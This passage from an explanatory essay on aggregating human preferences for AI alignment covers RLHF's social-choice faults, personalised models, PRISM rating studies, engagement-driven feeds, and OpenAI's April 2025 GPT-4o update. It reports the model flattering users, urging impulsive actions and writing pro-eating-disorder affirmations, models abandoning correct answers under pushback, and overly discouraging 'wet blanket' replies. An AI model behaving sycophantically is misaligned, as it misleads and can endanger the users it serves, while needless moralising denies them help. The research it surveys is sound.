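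Some of these faults look fixable. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 result that a reweighted version of the fit respects both unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities. They also cite a defence of ordinary RLHF, which does select the majority winner if only one person judges each pair. But such data contain no split votes on any pair.

### Ranges of reward and limits on harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which keeps a record of disagreement by giving each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people may disagree about the answer, or that different raters judged it by different standards.

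The experiment trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The training data did not show which standard applied to which pair. The models were then tested on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, to see how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 25% of the prompts. A distributional one that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so for 13%, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions (66% against 68%).

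Judging an answer by the bottom of its range makes sense when a bad answer could help somebody build a weapon. If every answer were judged this way, a few objectors could block almost any of them. The ranges also come from the same comparisons as before, so they can show that people are divided about the Pell Grant, but not reliably how much each side stands to gain or lose.

Another approach is to limit the harm to any one person or group. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that these weights vary between people. A developer who knows the weights can then use standard optimisation methods to find the model with the highest total welfare among those that harm nobody by more than a chosen amount. Making the worst-off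 person as well off as possible is a special case.

This would protect the students who need the grant, but the developer would have to learn each person's or group's preferences separately, including how strong they are. People would then have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe rules under which nobody gains by lying. One rule follows the preferences of a person chosen at random, and another holds a separate vote on each choice the model might face. Exaggerating doesn't help in the vote because it counts only which side each person is on, but this means it ignores how strongly people feel, which is the information needed to protect the students.

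### A model for each person

A chatbot can give different people different answers, and Gârbacea (2026) argues that it should in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, pooled training produces a direct model and serves the 40% badly. A user in the minority on formality, length and style gets answers that don't suit them on any of the three. A personalised model could suit this user better without making anyone else's answers worse.

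A company can personalise a language model without the cost of training a separate model for each user. It can put a description of the user's preferences into the prompt, or attach a small set of extra parameters to a shared model. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models.

Even knowing which groups people belong to can help. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that serves different answers to different groups, which may overlap. It matches the best possible worst-case guarantee for every group at once, even though each person makes only one comparison. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everybody. That group therefore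 got about 93% of what its best single policy would have delivered, compared with 78% under Nash learning. The distortion can fall almost to 1 if the members of a group share a favourite, but the worst-case guarantee doesn't improve if membership is unrelated to what people like.

In the college example, the useful group is low-income families, so the chatbot would need a family's income or an estimate of it. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalised systems can infer health, politics and sexual orientation from harmless-looking preferences. A model with information about someone's weaknesses can also exploit them, or slowly steer what the person wants towards what suits the company. Gârbacea replies that a model built for the majority also manipulates people, by making them more alike. This seems a weak answer, because imposing one style on everyone is much less dangerous than being able to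 pick the argument that will work on one lonely person. Gârbacea's proposed safeguards are more convincing. Users could see, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them, and outside auditors could check for manipulation.

Even a personalised model still requires some adding up of preferences. Gârbacea would let users set tone, length, format and technical level, but the rules on factual accuracy, safety and harm to other people would be the same for everyone. Value-laden topics would fall in between and need extra safeguards. Somebody has to decide for the whole population what users can set, and Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a right to challenge the result.

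A model of one person doesn't avoid the problem of the smart pantry that keeps buying Doritos, either. If it learns from what a user rewards in the moment, it may serve a habit the user would like to break, and serve it so well that the user never reconsiders. Gârbacea answers that people also have preferences about their preferences. Many don't want to live in a filter bubble, for instance, and a system could learn that too. It would then have to decide which of a user's conflicting wishes to follow, as Yudkowsky's AI had to do with Fred's hatred of Steve.

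### Faults in the comparisons

A different rule can fix the colour example, because the five people's comparisons already show that most of them prefer blue. The same is true of unanimous preferences that the fit reverses. But no rule can recover the hidden value of answer A, because evenly split votes don't show how strongly people feel. That requires collecting more information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the population, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people it contains and in what proportions, but one is not. It can also help to ask people to pick the best of three answers, or to record how long they take to choose, since a slow choice suggests a close one.

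Other gaps come from who the raters are and which answers they compare. Dai and Fleisig point out that each rater in RLHF sees only a small fraction of the answers, often to hand-picked prompts, whereas every voter in a textbook election ranks every candidate. The raters also may not resemble the people who will use the model. Gârbacea notes that existing datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people. A developer can give more weight to the few raters from an under-represented group, but can't do this for a group with no raters.

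Raters' choices may also be a poor guide to what they want. Dai and Fleisig mention that raters tend to favour long or flattering answers. If most raters share such a bias, a maximal lottery will reproduce it just as a Borda count does, and a personalised model will learn each user's own version of it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own proposal, asking whether picking between pairs of sentences realistically shows what someone prefers. An answer that suits a comedy show may be wrong for an office, and a rater who sees only the text can't know which setting it is for.

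Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting raters choose how to give their views, including in their own words, which a language model would turn into rankings. A rater could write that an answer was charming but avoided the question, which they couldn't express with a click. The language model would have to rank that answer above or below the other one, and the rater might disagree with the ranking.

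## What people told researchers they wanted from AI, and what they rated highly

Most datasets used for RLHF record which answer a rater picked but not why. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to describe in their own words what they wanted from an AI, then had them rate real answers. Researchers can use this public dataset to compare what each person said they wanted with how that person rated the answers.

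### The survey and the conversations

The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who took part between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They first used sliders to rate how important it was to them that an AI be factual, helpful, safe and creative, write well, present several viewpoints, and reflect their values. They also wrote a few sentences telling an ideal AI how to behave.

Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to language models. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about the participant's values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, they rated their favourite first answer on the same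 seven qualities, said how much each quality had influenced their choice, and wrote comments.

How important people rated a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with how important they rated it when explaining their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may struggle to describe their preferences in general terms, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. Someone who cares about safety may have found none of the answers safe, or may never have raised a subject where safety mattered. Others may have enjoyed a provocative model for the length of a paid task.

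The ratings also showed that it would be hard to serve everyone with one model. In the American sample, even the most popular model's answer had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among those on the screen.

### One word, several meanings

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 written instructions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned in 49% of the instructions, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%), and protection from harm (21%).

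These figures show what came to mind in instructions that averaged only about 40 words, and people may not mention what they take for granted. On the sliders, people rated the importance of factual answers at about 89 out of 100 on average, so the figures don't show that the other 51% don't mind falsehoods.

Most people who asked for truthfulness wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more meant different things:

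- Some wanted the AI to collect information from all sides and let them make up their own minds.
- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller number mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking.
- Some wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness or censorship would suppress.

These requests can conflict. If nearly all experts agree on a question, one user may want the AI to state the consensus, while another may want it to give the dissenters equal space. A count of the word "truthful" would treat both users as wanting the same thing, and a single pooled reward model would have to favour one of them.

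People openly disagreed on other subjects. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected.

People also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A rater choosing between two answers can't express a rule like this, because the choice covers only one situation.

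The percentages are approximate because the coders had to interpret the instructions to sort them, and they often disagreed. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers. Agreement between the two people was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with a human coder slightly more, at 0.55. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this moderate agreement. They trace much of the disagreement between the two people to different but consistent readings of categories such as helpfulness, which is the same trouble with words that the participants had.

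People who want the truth also don't always choose it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of these contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is too small to tell how often this happens.

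### Comparing answers to the same message

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used 29,347 PRISM ratings from the 1,396 people to test whether their stated priorities matched how they rated answers. A high score may reflect a generous rater or an easy question rather than a good answer, so they compared only answers to the same message that the same person had rated.

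Suppose Dina rates four answers 90, 70, 60 and 40. Her average is 65, so the analysis uses the differences from it: +25, +5, −5 and −25. Emil, a harsher judge, rates the same answers 60, 40, 30 and 10, but his differences are the same. The analysis treats features of the text the same way, comparing an answer's length with the average length of the answers beside it.

Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any of the other eleven text features Chen and colleagues measured, although the survey included no question about it. Answers that were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) longer than their rivals scored about 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals or phrases such as "as an AI" with scores 2.1 points lower. The association with length appeared even though the PRISM researchers had told the models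 to write only about 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

The next question was whether people who gave a quality a high priority also rewarded it more. To answer that, Chen and colleagues needed a measure of how factual or safe each answer was, and they tried three:

- **A text measure** counted something in the answer. For "factual and informative", it counted numbers and capitalised words. For safety, it counted cautious phrases.
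- **A fitted mixture** combined all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' own judgments of the quality.
- **A reputation score** was the average judgment that other participants had made of the model that wrote the answer. The person rating the answer never saw this score.

The table shows how many extra points people gave for more of a quality when their priority for it was one standard deviation higher, averaged over the seven qualities.

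| How the quality was measured | Extra rating points |
|---|---|
| Text measure | 0.08 |
| Fitted mixture | 0.42 |
| Reputation score | 0.93 |

People who cared more about a quality tended to favour models that others thought were strong on it. The first figure alone would not reveal a link between people's priorities and what they reward, because it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

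The text measures were mostly poor substitutes for what people perceived. The number of figures and names in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought it was, though longer answers seemed more factual to them.

People who gave qualities high priority might simply have liked good models. To check this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with a model's reputation for a different quality, and the average effect disappeared (−0.06). But models with a good reputation for one quality usually had a good reputation for the others too. With that general reputation removed, the effect fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. The reputation scores may also do better partly because averaging many people's judgments removes noise. Even 0.93 points is small when the gap between a person's highest and lowest scores for one message was typically 52 points.

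### Asking for a shorter answer

People's comments on their conversations were more specific than their survey answers. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests about length, and found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less credit for length in their ratings than people who had asked for longer ones. This held even when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. A rough extrapolation from the published figures suggests that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give almost no credit for length. People's relative priorities among the seven surveyed qualities had no detectable connection with how much credit they gave for length.

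The rules missed about four fifths of the requests that a human coder would have found, and about a quarter of those they flagged were mistaken. Requests also had no detectable connection with ratings in the same conversation, which is puzzling. Still, "keep it short" seems to have been a better predictor of how a person would rate length than "I value helpfulness" was. The comparison is a little unfair to surveys, because a slider for length might have worked just as well. Chen and colleagues recommend testing direct questions of that kind.

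### Predicting one person's choices

If people's words and past ratings show what they want, they should help to predict which answers those people will prefer. Chen and colleagues began with a pooled model that used no personal information. Given two answers that a person had scored differently, it predicted which one scored higher 65.8% of the time. These are some of the changes they tried:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
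|---|---|
| Add the person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add their stated priorities, matched with models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Add their stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a stronger pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 |

No source of personal information improved accuracy by more than 0.13 percentage points, or 13 more correct predictions in 10,000 comparisons. Improving the pooled model gave 111 more.

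Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length. But half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is too few to measure one person's tastes well. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the estimates had almost no correlation (about 0.02). Simulations showed that we should expect a correlation this low from such short histories, even if the differences are real.

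*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation with 530 of the original participants, re-recruited in 2025. They talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which.

| Version | Favourite first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, with settings learned for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
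| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled ratings produced most of the improvement. The individual settings added about 1.5 points out of 100 and made no detectable difference to which model people ranked first after a full conversation. This may be partly because different people ask about different things, so a model trained on everyone's ratings can infer some personal tastes from the question alone.

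The version that received a description of the user came last, behind a model that knew nothing about them. For some participants, the description contained only facts such as age, gender and employment. For others, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, interpreted their preferences directly, summarising what they seemed to want from what they had written, said and rated. The versions with descriptions gave shorter answers, which accounted for much of the gap. The researchers also used fairly small models, which may make poor use of a description. Companies' best models might do better.

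The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant. It read the person's profile and their conversations with all four versions, then guessed which version they had ranked first. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But participants weren't fully consistent either, and ranked their highest-rated version first in only 69% of cases, even though they rated and ranked the same conversations.

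### Preferences formed when asked

This inconsistency may arise because people sometimes have no preference until asked for one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when pollsters asked them the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for something similar in PRISM. One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same short greeting back each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. This person probably had no strong views about the greeting. Another participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the same neutral answer 87 and 54. Unlike the greeting, this answer gave the participant something to judge, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.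 The score may have depended on which of these came to mind.

Raters can also be consistent and still mean different things by the same word. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each rater will give the same answer again, so somebody has to ask them what they mean.

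Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and the two scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of them. They judged that 25 of the 44 inconsistencies they examined closely were non-attitudes, meaning ratings that didn't reflect a real preference. They had picked those cases because the scores conflicted, so the result doesn't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. Participants also rated answers side by side, so they may have scored the same answer differently depending on the answers next to it.

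Throwing out inconsistent raters can favor some opinions over others. In another dataset, of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A company that did this would probably get a more cautious model, partly because it had changed whose opinions counted. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

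Asking people to explain their choices may not help much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifty people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person chose a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The person was then shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

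The shoppers who explained their choice of identical stockings made a similar mistake, but Wu's participants chose between two different answers. They may have had a real preference when they clicked and then forgotten which answer they preferred, since the page no longer showed the two side by side. Some of their explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped one. So the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a choice reflects what someone wants, but not that the choices were meaningless.

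In PRISM-X, researchers showed participants the instructions they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. That suggests people's general wishes are stable, even if their scores for particular answers are not. But people may readily agree with a statement when told it is their own. Asking them to write new instructions before showing them the old ones would have been a stronger test.

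### When to take people at their word

The gap between what people say they want and what they rate highly could come from poor measurement, poor self-knowledge, or preferences that people form on the spot. All three probably contribute, but they have different implications for a system meant to serve people.

In PRISM, the gap between what people said they wanted and what they rated highly narrowed when researchers used other people's perceptions instead of word counts. This makes poor measurement the explanation with the most direct support from PRISM. If it is the main problem, developers should keep listening to what people say they want, but find out what they mean. For example, a developer could ask someone who wants truthful answers whether that means citing sources or including dissenting views, and could let someone who wants concise answers choose between examples of different lengths.

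Even if people don't know what drives their choices, their ratings aren't always a better guide than their words to what they want. Suppose a user asks for factual answers and then gives a high score to a long, mistaken one because it looks well informed. Her rating doesn't show that she prefers errors, since she mistook the answer for a factual one, much as Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Her words are the better guide to her goal, and a fact-checker can judge better than she can whether an answer meets it. But she can tell whether an answer felt too long, so if she asks for brief answers and keeps giving detailed ones high scores, her ratings deserve some weight.

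If people had no preference before they were asked, an interpreter has nothing to discover. This hardly matters for a greeting, and the developer can ignore the score. But people may need information and time to form a view on a contested political question, and whoever chooses the wording and the information will influence what they decide. A developer could at least ask the question in several ways and let people say they have no opinion.

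The small gains from personal information are a problem for interpretation too. An interpreter is meant to capture what a person wants better than a pooled count does, but in PRISM, knowing someone's priorities, comments and past ratings barely improved predictions of what that person would prefer. Predicting ratings may be the wrong test. If people reward length and flattery in the moment, an interpreter that had worked out what they would endorse on reflection might predict their ratings worse. But it would then need another way to show that it was right. The obvious way is to ask people whether they agree with its account of them, and Wu's participants agreed with most of what they were told about their own choices.

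## The ChatGPT update that pleased users too much

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, which it had used ratings from ordinary users to help train. It withdrew the new version within days because the model flattered people. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

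OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared soon after the withdrawal, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more technical detail.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, but with several reward signals. Some measured whether an answer was correct, helpful or safe, and others measured whether users liked it. OpenAI chose how much weight to give each signal. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory of users, and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

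For example, suppose the main signal puts an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher by half a point. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts give no weights.

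Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to get more favourable ones. A good result was therefore weak evidence that training on this feedback had improved the model in any other way.

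Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the checks required for a release measured. OpenAI released the update because it had good numbers, and the case against it rested on a few people's impressions. Coca-Cola had discounted its focus groups in much the same way. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call", but the decision was easier to defend beforehand. The testers were employees experienced in judging models, and following their hunch would have meant putting their taste above what users appeared to want.

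The rollout finished on 25 April. According to OpenAI, the new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an AI newsletter article, recounts a test that Bloomberg reported. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them.

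By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to block future releases over such problems even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### What a thumbs-up measures

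A thumbs-up is good evidence that somebody liked an answer when they read it. That is nearly all a company needs to know about a joke, but the value of advice depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose Dina tells ChatGPT that she plans to leave her job and open a café. ChatGPT might call the plan brave, or it might point out that the rent would be more than the café is likely to earn. She would rate either answer within a minute of reading it, and if the café closed a year later, she would be unlikely to go back and change her rating.

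She might approve of the flattering answer because she enjoys praise, even though she half knows it is empty. Or she might mistake it for sound advice. In that case, thinking about it more calmly wouldn't change her rating, because she still wouldn't know about the rent.

More ratings of the same kind don't help. Suppose 60% of users prefer the flattering answer when they read it, but only 30% would prefer it if they could see how things turned out. With a hundred ratings, the company's estimate will usually fall between 50% and 70%, and with a million, between 59.9% and 60.1%. The larger sample gives a more precise measure of momentary approval but brings the company no closer to the 30%. The extra data could even do harm if the company gives the ratings more weight because the margin of error is smaller.

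Asking people different questions straight after a conversation may not solve this. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. They rated the sycophantic model's answers higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction, because people may keep returning to an adviser that makes their lives worse. However, the participants only said they would return, and they had not yet lived with the results of the advice.

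### One more chip

Companies that run websites have long had this problem with clicks and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. Like the smart pantry, the host may be feeding a habit, though if the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

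Their model divides a user into two parts. The reflective part, which they call system 2, gets some value from each post or video until it has had enough. The impulsive part, system 1, sometimes reaches for the next item whether or not system 2 is still interested. Four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
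- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item makes system 1 reach for another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average the user enjoys 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items and then consumes another *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) after losing interest. The user gains *v* − *W* from each enjoyed item and loses *W* on each later one. If *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, the user enjoys five items on average, gains 5 in total from them, and loses 1 on each item after that.

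| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |
| more than 5/6 | the user stays away | 0 |

A company that tries to lengthen sessions will keep making its content more moreish, and sessions will get longer until the user gains nothing from visiting. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user stops visiting altogether.

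The company could also have reached an average of nine items per session by making its content better, with *p* staying at 0 and *q* rising to 8/9. The user's net benefit would then be 9 instead of 1. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which has happened. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants to make users happy and that it goes wrong by treating what people do as what they want.

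The same qualities can make an item both harder to resist and more worthwhile, so removing everything moreish would not solve the problem. If *v* rises from 2 to 2.4 as *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, the user's net benefit rises from 5 to 6. If *v* then reaches 2.64 as *p* reaches 0.8, the net benefit falls to 4.2, because the further improvement in content is too small to make up for the added moreishness.

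The model fits ChatGPT only loosely. A conversation doesn't move on to the next item by itself, and users click a thumb deliberately. Still, a person can enjoy agreement now but want good advice overall, and a company that trains on the enjoyment may increase it while making the advice worse. The model also assumes that users know what a visit is worth to them on average, which is why they eventually quit. Dina might never connect the failure of her café with ChatGPT's praise, so she might not quit, and the company might not be warned that anything was wrong.

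### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what people engaged with on Twitter to what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each person and hid them. Twitter chose these by predicting engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets in random order and asked about every tweet.

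The table shows the difference between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a moderate one.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
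| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one, so by that measure they preferred it. When Milli and colleagues asked them, users preferred the ranked tweets only very slightly overall, and on politics they preferred the recent ones. So engagement was of some use as a guide to what people wanted, but it was misleading on politics, where ranking by it promoted the most anger.

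The researchers then made a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets went into the feed. This feed had more happiness than Twitter's ranked feed and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility.

It also had a drawback, because nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Given a deliberate choice, users had mostly opted not to hear from their opponents. A variant reduced this problem by using hostility to break ties, but the researchers came up with that rule and users hadn't asked for it. The pool of tweets was also small, and Twitter's ranking had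 picked about half of it. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of engagement cause the trouble. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about values such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. On average, people's own values correlated positively with those in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those the feed promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and a repeat of the study found that Republicans' values slightly matched those the feed promoted.

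Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies barely matched them, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so it might match users' stated values better by giving replies less weight, without surveying anybody. But the evidence on individual behaviour is thin, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

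Users click thumbs-up on ChatGPT to show approval, as they do when they like a social media post but not when they reply to one angrily. OpenAI could therefore interpret every click correctly and still train a model that flatters users.

### The case for trusting what people choose

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's wishes are the person's real preferences, and Sugden's argument about the prize-winner applies to that assumption. A man who says in a survey that he wants less political argument in his feed, and then spends an hour enjoying one, may be describing the person he would like to be. Economists have often trusted choices more than survey answers, partly because what people say may not predict what they do, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

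Some people also valued the model that OpenAI's critics complained about. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) mentions a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Dependence can be harmful, but an outsider can't tell from the attachment alone whether someone has lost an honest adviser or gained comfort they had few other ways to get. A company that overrules such users is being paternalistic and needs a reason.

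Dina asked for an opinion of her plan, so an honest answer gives her what she asked for. It also leaves the decision to her, because she can read about the rent and open the café anyway. Somebody who writes "I've already signed the lease, so just cheer me on" has made a different request, and a lecture about rent would override it. The person who asked for affirmations about hunger had also said clearly what they wanted, so the reason to refuse is the danger to their health, not a better interpretation of their request.

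OpenAI proposed letting users choose between several default personalities. A user who picks a blunt personality in the settings, before any particular plan is at stake, gives better evidence of what they want from an adviser than a user who has just been complimented. The choice would still need limits, because someone who is unwell may choose the personality that makes things worse.

### Sycophancy in newer models

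Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. They used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three datasets of human preferences. In one of them, Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 10.6 and 1.5 points.

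These gaps are small, and they were often largest when the user's claim had merit. But when Chatbot Arena users made moral claims that were wrong, the gap rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from paid annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging answers to their own messages, which may be why they voted more readily for answers that agreed with them.

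Most sycophancy may not come from ratings. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models at each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the earlier increase in flattering advice came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers that developers selected. But other companies' models wrote many of those examples, and those models may have learned to flatter from ratings.

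Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined thirteen versions of open models. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. Yang and colleagues found the reverse on their own test of this behaviour, with high rates in the text predictors. Such models often write garbled answers that are hard to score, so the disagreement may come partly from measurement. OpenAI added the thumbs signal in GPT-4o to a model that had already been through the earlier stages, and neither study rules out that signal as a cause of sycophancy. But the results suggest that a company couldn't get rid of sycophancy just by ignoring its users' ratings.

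Personal information can make the problem worse by giving a model more of the user's opinions to agree with. Across fourteen models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Long passages of unrelated analytical text slightly reduced it, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the increase.

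After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy" with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on a related problem, emotional reliance on the model among users under 18. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but also notes a slight increase in "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

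A test that only counted agreement would score a model as improved if it just became more discouraging. To avoid this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader first judges whether the user's claim is right. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. But the labellers were all researchers on the study, and other people might draw the line between support and flattery differently on a contested moral question.

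## Asking the public to write an AI's rules

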